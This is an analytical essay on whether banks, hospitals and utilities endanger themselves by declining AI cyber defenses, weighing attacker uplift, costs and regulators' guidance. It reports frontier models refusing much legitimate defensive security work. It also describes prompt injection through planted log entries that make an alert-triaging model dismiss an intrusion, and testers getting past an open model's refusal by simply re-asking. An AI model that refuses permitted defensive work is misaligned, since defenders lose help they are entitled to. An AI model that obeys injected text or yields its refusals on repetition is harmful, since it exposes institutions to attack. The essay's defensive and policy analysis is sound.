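# When Declining to Deploy AI Defenses Makes Regulated Institutions Less Safe

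## What AI defenses do and what it means to decline them

An AI defense is an AI system that a defender uses to find or repair flaws in software, or to detect or respond to attacks. Banks, hospitals and power utilities can buy such systems. They are regulated institutions, meaning that a public authority supervises their operations for safety or stability, and they tend to adopt new technology slowly because their failures can stop payments, surgery or electricity. An institution declines to deploy when it leaves an available AI defense unused, whether by banning it, delaying it, configuring it so that it cannot act, or switching it off. Whether declining is cautious, as most people would call it, depends on what the unused system would have done. The easiest way to see that is to follow one attack from start to finish.

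### One intrusion at an imaginary bank

Suppose a mid-sized bank lets its staff log in from home through a gateway, a server that is exposed to the internet. On day 0, the gateway's maker announces a flaw that lets a stranger run commands on it, and releases a fix. The bank does not install the fix immediately, because a bad update can lock out every branch. Its change management process requires testing and approval before anyone alters a live system. Engineers test the fix on a copy of the gateway, get a committee's approval, and install it during the maintenance window on day 12. The bank's patch latency, the time between the release of a fix and its installation, is 12 days.

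Attackers read the announcement too, and on day 3 one of them uses the flaw. The time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack, is therefore three days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. From day 3 to day 12, the bank runs a gateway that attackers know how to break into. If attackers had found the flaw first and used it a week before the announcement, the time to exploit would be minus seven days, and even a bank that patched within an hour of the announcement would have been exposed for a week. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports a sharp rise in such cases. Exploited flaws are now the most common way into a system. *When machines attack*, a Bank for International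 Settlements paper by Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026), cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 13% with abused login credentials.

AI can help before an attacker gets in. The gateway's maker could have used a model to check its code before selling the product, and the bank can do the same with software it writes itself. Claude Security, a scanning product from the AI company Anthropic, reports each suspected flaw in a body of code with a category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested repair. A person must approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The bank usually has no source code for software it has bought. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a model that can examine compiled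 programs without source code, but even a bank that found the gateway flaw this way would have to wait for the maker's fix. The bank can still use AI to rank the hundreds of fixes pending in any month by exposure and signs of active attack. This can move the gateway to the front of the queue, but it helps little if the committee still meets only every second Thursday.

At 11:40 p.m. on day 5, a Friday, an attacker breaks into the gateway. The gateway holds little of value, so the attacker collects the passwords stored on it and uses them to log in to other machines, which security teams call lateral movement. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to others, according to Crisanto and colleagues, who draw on the security company CrowdStrike. At that pace, the attacker reaches a second server at 12:09 a.m.

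The relevant defense in this half hour is endpoint detection and response, software on computers and servers that watches for signs of attack and can block an attack or isolate the affected machine. Antivirus programs traditionally looked for known malicious files, but Adrian and colleagues point out that the great majority of detected intrusions involve no malicious software and run through authorized routes. The software therefore has to judge behavior, such as an accountant's account reading a password store at midnight, and it uses machine learning to do this. If the bank has given the software the power to act, it can cut the gateway off from the network before the attacker moves on. In monitor-only mode, it only raises an alert. An analyst on the night shift opens the alert at 12:30, when the attacker has already had 21 minutes on the second server. The bank chose monitor-only mode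 because the software might mistake an overnight batch job for an attack and isolate the server that clears card payments.

If an attacker copies customer records out of a bank, an AI system that has learned each server's ordinary traffic can flag a database that suddenly sends forty gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. If somebody then uses the records to take over customers' accounts, another AI defense, the fraud model that scores each payment, may hold the transfers. To recover, the bank has to work out which machines the attacker touched, rebuild them, and decide what to bring back first. Much of this work is reading logs, which AI can speed up a good deal. In July 2026 an AI agent under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crisanto and colleagues report that Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days.

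### How a defense goes unused

At every one of these points the bank might have had no AI defense running, and for quite different reasons.

| Form | What it looks like at the bank | Who decides | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A policy bars AI systems from live networks | The bank or its supervisor | Yes |
| Delay for validation | A risk team tests the detection software for nine months before anyone turns it on | The bank | Yes |
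| Monitor-only mode | The software raises alerts and only analysts may isolate a machine | The bank | Yes, if the reason is fear of a wrong action |
| Shutdown after an incident | The software cuts off a payments server by mistake and the bank turns it off | The bank, its supervisor or the vendor | Yes |
| Cost | The budget covers neither the license nor the staff to handle the findings | The bank | No |
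| Refusal of access | An AI company rejects the bank's application, or a government blocks the sale | The supplier or a government | No |

A choice is precautionary when an institution could have the defense but leaves it unused, or only partly used, for fear of what the defense might do. The argument over whether holding back makes institutions less safe concerns these choices, because they rest on a judgment about safety that can be wrong. A rural hospital that cannot pay for the software has made no such judgment. An institution that a supplier has turned away has not declined anything. The supplier may well be acting out of caution, but it worries that a customer will use the tool to attack someone else.

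Some cases are harder to classify. A few weeks in monitor-only mode is a normal stage of installing detection software, and it becomes a way of declining only when nobody plans to end it. A project described as being in "validation" can simply have no staff. The terms of sale can also lead an institution to decline. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default requires that customers' data be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring when they use its Mythos models, the ones it rates most capable in cybersecurity, though some existing customers may keep an exemption. A bank that turns the model down because its confidentiality rules forbid such storage is a precautionary case, even if it describes the outcome as a lack of access, because it had access on terms it judged too risky.

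The attacker, of course, benefits equally from every row of the table.

### Why the question sharpened in 2026

Fraud models and detection software used machine learning long before 2026, but that year frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, became much better at attacking software. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Earlier models could also find flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning them into working attacks. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks drawn from real flaws, it succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 120 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly sixteen days after the Mythos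 announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network where a full intrusion takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 14 to 20 hours. The model completed it in six of ten attempts. Crisanto and colleagues, who collect these results, add that the simulation had no active defenders, so it is better evidence about weakly guarded companies than about a bank with a staffed security team.

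A model that can break into software is useful to attackers and defenders alike, so developers gave defenders access first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, including one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI had started a somewhat more open program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. People and companies prove who they are and what they defend, and the models then refuse fewer of their requests. By April OpenAI was extending the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

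Defenders outside these programs got much less. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% and the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Those requests most resemble an attack, so an ordinary hospital security team loses less than the figures suggest, but it still loses something. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. Governments can also restrict access. In June, a US export-control directive led Anthropic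 to briefly cut off access to its newest models.

Access has widened since. In August Anthropic began running Claude Security's scans on Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so that business customers could receive the model's findings and suggested patches without being able to prompt it. In October it opened its verification program to applications at three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Claude Mythos 5.2, the current model. Mythos 5.2 remains open only to vetted organizations. OpenAI released its closest counterpart, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026, with access restricted to authorized security researchers (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*).

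In April 2026, if an institution had no frontier model working on its defense, the most likely reason was that nobody would sell it one. By the end of the year, that explained fewer cases, and more of the remaining ones were due to cost or choice. Restricted access also gave defenders only a temporary head start. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, trailed the closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap held, open models as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November.

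### Two risks to compare

An institution deciding whether to deploy an AI defense faces two risks. It could suffer an attack that the tool would have stopped or softened, or the tool itself could do harm. If A is the expected yearly loss from attacks with the tool off, B is the same loss with it on, and H is the expected yearly harm from the tool, then declining is safer only when H is larger than A − B.

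Some invented numbers show that the imaginary bank's decision can depend on the cost of an outage, even when the threat from attackers stays the same. Suppose a serious intrusion costs the bank $100 million, and the detection software, with power to isolate machines, lowers the yearly chance of one from 4% to 3%. The software then saves an expected $1 million a year. Suppose it also wrongly isolates the payments server once every five years. If that outage costs $3 million, H is $600,000 a year and the bank should switch the software on. If it costs $10 million, H is $2 million a year and the bank is better off without it.

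All of these quantities are hard to measure. A rises as attackers get better tools, so a bank's decision that was right in 2024 may be wrong now. A also depends on the fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures that take over when an AI defense is off. A bank with a full night shift gives up less by declining than a clinic whose only technician leaves at five.

H includes more than false alarms. Adrian and colleagues warn that AI systems can have weaknesses and give attackers more to target. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards, the kind it supplies to vetted defenders, carry extra risks from misuse and model misbehavior. If many institutions rely on the same product, one faulty update can also disable all of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure. An individual bank has little reason to count other institutions' losses, but a supervisor has reason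 to count them all.

The balance of risks and benefits can also differ between tools at the same institution. A code scanner can do little direct damage to a live system if a person must approve every patch, but software that can isolate a payments server without approval can do a lot. A bank could sensibly use the scanner fully and keep the isolation software in monitor-only mode, at least until it knows how often that software is wrong.

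## The case that declining is the greater danger

The argument that institutions endanger themselves by holding back runs as follows.

1. Attackers will use AI whatever any one institution decides.
2. AI makes attacks cheaper and faster.
3. Some AI defenses offset part of that advantage.
4. So an institution that leaves those defenses unused faces a higher risk than it would if it used them.

There is good evidence that attackers are adopting AI and that their costs are falling. It is much less clear how much AI defenses reduce the attackers' advantage, and the conclusion that declining is the greater danger doesn't account for any harm the defenses themselves cause.

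### Attackers adopt AI regardless

Attackers can still use AI against a bank that bans it from its own network. Activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, according to CrowdStrike figures that Adrian and colleagues cite. CrowdStrike can count only the AI use it recognizes, and it sells defenses, so the figure is better evidence that this activity is rising than of how much it rose. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, that AI had conducted almost entirely. It also cites reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is relaying other people's reports, and as a consultancy it has a commercial interest in the subject.

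AI companies can slow attackers down by withholding their best models, but not for long. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of the institute's tasks, testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the first premise is still partly a forecast for the very strongest capabilities.

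### The price of an attack

In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full attack chain, meaning every step of an intrusion, uses about 100 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, roughly a fifth as much on other frontier models such as GPT-5.5, and perhaps $50 to $100 on a cheap model such as DeepSeek or Grok.

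The AI Security Institute reported much lower costs. A run of the same length on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither publication explains the gap. One likely reason is that AI companies charge much less for text a model has already processed, and a model carrying out a long attack rereads its history at every step.

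These prices are all per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts in April, and a later version did so in six of ten. At six in ten, the bulletin's estimate comes to roughly $8,000 to $17,000 per successful intrusion. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model, so the $1.19 typically paid for only part of an intrusion.

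That objection has weakened since. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not buy the same attack for $50.

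Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why it matters to a bank or a clinic whether an attack costs $10,000 or $50. They argue that many badly defended organizations have survived so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly, which made them easy to break into. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

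Suppose a criminal group expects one in ten attacks on small clinics to succeed, and each success to bring in $20,000. An attack is then worth $2,000 on average. If an attack takes a skilled person two weeks and costs $10,000, the group won't attack. If the cost fell to $500, it would attack every clinic it could find, even though the clinics are no weaker than before.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators rely partly on attackers' habits, such as reused tools and regular working hours, but an AI system can write new tools and work around the clock. Much of this was prediction when Murphy and Stone wrote in the summer of 2025, but the falling prices since then are consistent with it.

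Attacks are also getting faster. Aldasoro and colleagues note that hacking suits AI unusually well because each step produces machine-readable output and shows at once whether it worked. *Uplifted Attackers* describes how one of its two authors wrote working exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the software's public change history. Defenders' fixes help attackers by showing them which code was broken. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, reports that current models can turn a fix into a usable attack in well under a day. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) therefore warns of "unpatchable" windows, in which no institution could test and install a fix before the attack arrives.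 Defenders also have less time after a break-in. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, 65% less than a year earlier, and in extreme cases they needed only seconds.

### Simulations without defenders

The best measurements of what AI attackers can do come from the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, which have no active defenders. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the networks also lack defensive tools and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. For that reason, the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. It planned to build networks with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response. The December network had stronger protections, but Thesis9 notes that it still had no security team watching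 it.

A bank with a staffed night shift and working detection software can give the results less weight. But a network where nobody is watching and nothing reacts is a fair model of an institution that has left its detection software off and sent its staff home. The simulations therefore help estimate the expected loss with the defense off, but they don't measure the loss with it on, and the case for deploying depends on the difference between the two.

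Industrial systems are a partial exception even to that. In April Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the equipment that runs physical plant. It got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached that equipment. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a later version had finished in three of ten attempts, so the first result should no longer reassure a power utility much.

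### What defenders get in return

The evidence for the third premise is strongest for finding flaws in code. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Aldasoro and colleagues call swift adoption of frontier models to review code and fix flaws "essential". Staff at the AI Security Institute used several frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of one of their own platforms, and every model found something worth fixing. Small trials like this show that there are flaws to find, but they do not measure how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

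Murphy and Stone are fairly restrained about most of the possible benefits. AI can write fixes, but software makers already produce most fixes in reasonable time, and the delay comes when customers have to install them. AI review of new code should mean fewer flaws per line, but most of the code in use is old, and the models of 2025 were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection, because a defender can observe the whole network while an attacker has to move through it to get anything done. But every company's network is different, so each must pay to fit the tools to its own systems and keep them running.

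The remaining benefit is an accurate inventory of machines, and the credit bureau Equifax shows how much that could help. In March 2017 Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used for its websites. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An AI system that continuously catalogued the network might well have found the forgotten application. But Equifax's own auditors had told it years earlier to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory, and it had not finished doing so, so it might not have acted on an AI system's alert either.

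The IMF comes closest to endorsing the whole argument. Adrian and colleagues call for "machine-speed defense", arguing that people cannot respond quickly enough to AI-conducted attacks. But they want such tools used "where appropriate", with strong human oversight and alongside controls that keep an intrusion from spreading. They also warn that AI defenses may not fully offset the new risks, because the tools need good data, careful integration and competent management, which many institutions lack.

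### Why adoption may not restore safety

In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools can shift the advantage toward attackers even when both sides adopt AI at the same pace, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system all the time. This makes the bulletin harder to use as an argument for AI defenses.

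Suppose a bank has 200 systems that outsiders can reach, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw an attacker could use. A human team has time to try five systems, while an attacker with AI can try all 200. Suppose also that the bank's own AI tools would halve the number of flaws. If an attacker tries *n* systems, each with a chance *p* of a usable flaw, the chance of finding at least one way in is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

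| Situation | Systems tried | Chance of a flaw in each | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Only the attacker uses AI | 200 | 1% | 87% |
| Both sides use AI | 200 | 0.5% | 63% |

These numbers are invented, and a way in does not always lead to disaster. In this example, the AI tools lower the bank's chance of having a way in from 87% to 63%, which is enough to support the argument for adopting them. The bank is still far less safe than before anyone had AI, so nobody should expect adoption to restore the old level of safety. To bring the figure below 10%, the bank would have to cut its flaws nearly twentyfold. It could also take 180 of the 200 systems off the internet, which would lower the figure to 18% without any AI tools.

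The same arithmetic suggests that the balance may later shift toward defenders. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The ESRB similarly expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenses to be stronger in the long run. Unchanging software has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them. Real software keeps changing, though, and each change can bring new flaws. Murphy and Stone mainly object that the model assumes defenders will spend the money, which trailing-edge organizations tend to do only after an attack.

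### Losses that fall on other institutions

The imaginary bank counted only its own losses when it compared its expected savings from the detection software with the harm the software might do. An intrusion at one institution can also hurt others, a kind of harm economists call an externality.

One argument against declining is that banks share suppliers. If fifty banks run the same payment software and one of them finds a flaw in it, all fifty benefit once the maker fixes it, but only the bank that searched pays for the search. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that firms will look for and disclose too few flaws, and they recommend coordinated scanning and information-sharing. This supports having somebody search the shared software with AI, but it does not follow that each of the fifty banks should do so separately.

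Institutions are also connected directly, through payments and the clearing and settlement of trades. The ESRB worries that an incident could spread through those links, or through customers who lose confidence and move their money. It expects the burden to fall hardest on smaller institutions, because licenses, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost about the same for a bank of any size. Outside finance, Murphy and Stone mention the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which led to panic buying of gasoline across the South.

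The externality can reverse the bank's decision. In the earlier example, the software cut the yearly chance of a $100 million intrusion by one percentage point, saving an expected $1 million a year, but its wrongful shutdowns cost $2 million, so the bank was right to leave it off. Now suppose an intrusion would also cost customers and other banks $150 million. The expected saving rises to $2.5 million a year, and a supervisor would want the software on. However, payments outages also hurt outsiders, which people who cite the externality usually forget. If merchants and other banks lose as much from each outage as the bank does, the expected harm from outages doubles to $4 million, and the software should stay off.

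A weak institution does not always endanger the rest. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI to attack small banks and crypto firms. One bank fails and several crypto firms suffer ruinous losses, but the attacks stay local and the wider financial system absorbs them.

### A head start for defenders

If AI gives attackers an advantage even when both sides have it, one remedy is to give it to defenders first. AI policy researchers call this differential access. A developer decides who gets a model by weighing how dangerous its abilities are against how important each defender is and how securely that defender could use them. Weaker models can go to everyone and stronger ones to vetted users. Even the most dangerous models should reach a few defenders, because a hostile state may build or steal something equivalent and catch everyone else unprepared. Project Glasswing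 and Trusted Access for Cyber are versions of this idea.

The hard cases are organizations that matter a great deal but could do little with access to a frontier model. A power company, for example, may run control equipment that is decades old and cut off from other networks, and employ nobody who understands AI. It makes more sense to equip the companies it already depends on, such as equipment makers, firms that monitor industrial networks, and specialists who test those networks for weaknesses. For a small utility or hospital, deploying an AI defense may largely mean choosing a supplier that has one.

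A head start helps defenders only if they use it. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a bank whose risk team spends nine months validating a new tool will switch it on after attackers have something comparable. This is the strongest practical argument against long delays, and it applies even to a bank that intends to deploy. It is a reason to start validation early, but not to skip it.

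### Two cases about boats

A US federal appeals court faced a similar question about safety equipment in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither heard the storm warnings that sent other tugs into shelter. Most of the industry did not yet supply its tugs with radios, but the court held that this was no excuse. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

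Hand gave a more general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, struck a tanker and sunk. Hand reasoned that a drifting barge endangers everything around it, and that its owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

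Neither case is about software, so they are only comparisons for AI defenses, not precedents. Hand's test resembles the bank's calculation if its terms are defined carefully. The probability must be the one percentage point that the software takes off the 4% chance of an intrusion, not the whole 4%. The burden must include wrongful shutdowns as well as the price of the license, and the loss must include other people's losses, which the bank's own accounts leave out.

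The *T.J. Hooper* gives only limited support to the case for deployment. Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and, if maintained, reasonably reliable. Detection software that can isolate machines can also stop a bank's payments by mistake, a kind of risk the radio did not carry. The comparison therefore fits a code scanner whose every patch needs a person's approval much better than it fits software that acts alone. The case does weaken one common defense of holding back, that other banks are holding back too.

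Murphy and Stone propose that legislatures let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices. The law would set a minimum standard, which governments could raise over time. California already allows such suits when a company's poor security exposes unencrypted personal data. Murphy and Stone expect the threat of lawsuits to motivate large companies, which have lawyers to assess that risk. Small companies may never hear of the rule, so Murphy and Stone suggest subsidized security audits for them.

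## The case for caution before deployment

People who argue for caution point out that regulated institutions provide services people need every day. Hospital patients need medicine, and bank customers need to pay for food. If detection software mistakes a nightly backup for ransomware and disconnects a ward's computers from the network, nurses can no longer see which drugs each patient is due, and the patients are about as badly off as if an attacker had disconnected the computers. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused similar disruption in July 2024, when it crashed computers at hospitals around the world.

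Few supervisors conclude from this that institutions should do without AI defenses. In May 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defenses so that they could "operate at comparable speed to AI-driven attacks". APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks and insurers, warned in an April letter that failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a disadvantage, but added that AI can create new risks. The cautious view is that an institution should have good evidence about a tool before giving it power over live systems. The ESRB concedes that rules on testing and change management can slow defenders down, but it considers them "needed to ensure system stability and resilience".

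The case for caution is mostly about H, the expected yearly harm from the tool in the imaginary bank's calculation. Supervisors give four reasons to think H is larger, or harder to know, than a buyer might assume.

### Results that vary between runs

A frontier model that checks the same code twice may report different flaws each time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and one different choice early in a long task can change the rest of the work. UK regulators warned of this in November 2026 and concluded that institutions must validate the output of such systems, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

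Change management relies on a fix doing the same thing on the bank's real gateway as it did on a test copy. If a tool's behavior varies, one successful test proves little, and the bank has to estimate an error rate instead. If the tool decides wrongly with probability *p*, the chance of *n* test decisions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3 ÷ *p*. So to be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the bank needs about 30,000 test decisions without an error. If the supplier then updates the model, the bank strictly ought to start counting again.

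Variation between runs matters much less for a code scanner than for software that isolates machines, where extra runs only create more opportunities for a wrong decision. If a scanner has a 70% chance of finding a certain flaw on each run, three independent runs will find it 97% of the time, and engineers can discard the false reports. They still can't treat a clean result as proof that the code has no flaws, because the model may overlook some kinds of flaw on every run.

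### A defense is also a target

An attacker who takes control of detection software can see every machine it monitors and use any power it has to disconnect them. Attackers already target defenses. Crisanto and colleagues describe a study in which Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common tactic these users used AI for was tampering with security controls to avoid detection. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, but nearly any intruder would benefit from disabling detection.

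AI gives attackers a new method, prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in text that a model will read. A model that investigates alerts has to read log entries, file names and emails, some of which the attacker may have written. A log entry describing the activity as an approved test might make the model dismiss the alert. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter*, a law firm's summary, lists prompt injection among the routes of attack that APRA expects institutions to control, along with insecure connections between systems and the manipulation of AI agents. APRA also found that institutions had not adapted their identity and access controls for non-human users. The G7 group of cyber experts likewise warns of vulnerabilities that arise from how AI systems are built and what data they use.

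An attacker might not need to take over the software. Anyone who can make the payments server look infected can get the software to take the server offline.

Supervisors also worry that AI systems will make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In Australia, APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) warns of "unintended actions and outcomes" from increasingly autonomous systems. US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks about their use of advanced AI. The questions cover whether banks use AI agents in cyber defense and whether they can control those agents, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

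Ordinary security software also has deep access, so part of this argument would count against any endpoint detection and response tool, even one without a language model. Deep access is a good reason to restrict what a tool may read and do, and to require a person's approval for actions that could do the most damage, but it is a weaker reason to leave the tool off, because the same intruders would then face fewer alarms.

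### Many institutions, few suppliers

Liz Oakes noted in a Bank of England speech that financial institutions mostly buy their AI, especially the most powerful models, from companies outside the financial sector. She warned that as firms rely more on a small number of suppliers, an outage at one could affect many firms at once. Outside AI is already used in important systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes that figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many firms rely on the same AI defense.

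Suppose 50 banks each lose a day of payments about once every five years because of their detection software. If the failures are independent, about ten outages happen each year, nearly always at one bank while the other 49 keep working. Now suppose all 50 use the same product, and the outages come from faulty updates that reach every bank. About once every five years, all 50 banks stop on the same day. Each bank's expected number of outages is the same in both cases, so a bank that considers only its own risk would not see the difference. Its customers would notice, because they could no longer pay from an account at another bank.

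Institutions that use the same supplier can also share its blind spots. If every bank searches its code with the same model, they will all miss the kinds of flaws that model misses, and an attacker using a different model may find the same kind of flaw at every bank.

APRA expects institutions to map their AI suppliers, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to plan for system-wide failures, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026). It also expects them to check whether they could realistically replace or leave a critical supplier. These demands make more sense than having each bank abstain. A bank that refuses the popular product loses all the protection it offers and barely reduces the industry's dependence on it. A supervisor could get most of the benefit of abstention by having suppliers send updates to a few customers first and making sure the largest banks do not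 all depend on one product.

### Access that a foreign government can cut

In June 2026, APRA executive board member Therese McCarthy Hockey described frontier AI as "a third-party risk, a concentration risk and a sovereign access risk" (Cyber Daily, *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights*, 2026). Sovereign access risk is the danger that a government will stop institutions in other countries from using a technology they depend on. The US had restricted Anthropic's newest models that month, and APRA cited the restrictions as a warning about relying on foreign suppliers (Maguire, *Australia's prudential regulator warns of frontier AI cyber risks*, 2026).

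The ESRB has the same concern about Europe. Mistral, in France, is the only prominent developer based in the EU, and nearly all the others are in the United States or China. The first controlled-access programs mainly served American institutions and, even after expanding, did not reach every EU country. The ESRB expects that governments may put export controls on models with strong cyber abilities, as they once did with encryption because it had both military and civilian uses. A government could also use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

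The seriousness of sovereign access risk depends on what a bank would lose if its access ended. A bank that spends three months using a foreign model to find flaws in its own code keeps the repairs it made, even if it then loses access. But if it has dismissed its night shift because the model handles the alerts, it suddenly loses its main defense, perhaps during an attack. The risk is therefore a strong argument for keeping a fallback, but it gives little reason to refuse a scanner, because the repairs remain after access ends.

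A bank could avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers, where no government can switch it off. But many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Anand and colleagues report that US regulators have also been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. According to Wraight, the trade body techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. On that view, a bank could use foreign models safely as long as it could change suppliers. In a more immediate response, APRA asked Australia's large lenders to share tools and insights with smaller ones.

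### The UK's November 2026 practices

On November 19, 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, published non-binding "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. The regulators did not make them part of their formal expectations or open them for consultation. The same day they published separate draft guidance on cyber resilience, which is open for comment until February 26, 2027. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the draft clarifies existing rules and adds no new ones.

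Much of the advice on AI is about moving faster, since attackers now need little time to exploit a flaw. The regulators want firms to replace periodic checks with continuous monitoring, starting with internet-facing systems and working inward. They also encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which installs a fix without interrupting the service.

In the same practices, the regulators warn that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses, but they must validate the results, and human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes".

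Automatic patching can be combined with human oversight, even though nobody approves each fix, if people make the important decisions in advance. The bank's engineers could decide which systems accept fixes automatically, how many machines receive a fix in the first hour, and what kind of fault stops the rollout. They would then influence the outcome even if they were asleep when the fix arrived. Hot patching also carries less risk than isolating a server because, when it works, customers never notice it.

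The phrase "capable of changing outcomes" also rules out some oversight that looks careful. An analyst who approves 400 isolation requests in a night without opening them changes nothing, and neither does one who studies each request for 40 minutes if intruders typically reach a second machine in 29. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had already questioned how much a person in the loop achieves. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more. On that view, a named executive who answers for the software's mistakes could satisfy regulators better than a tired analyst who approves each request.

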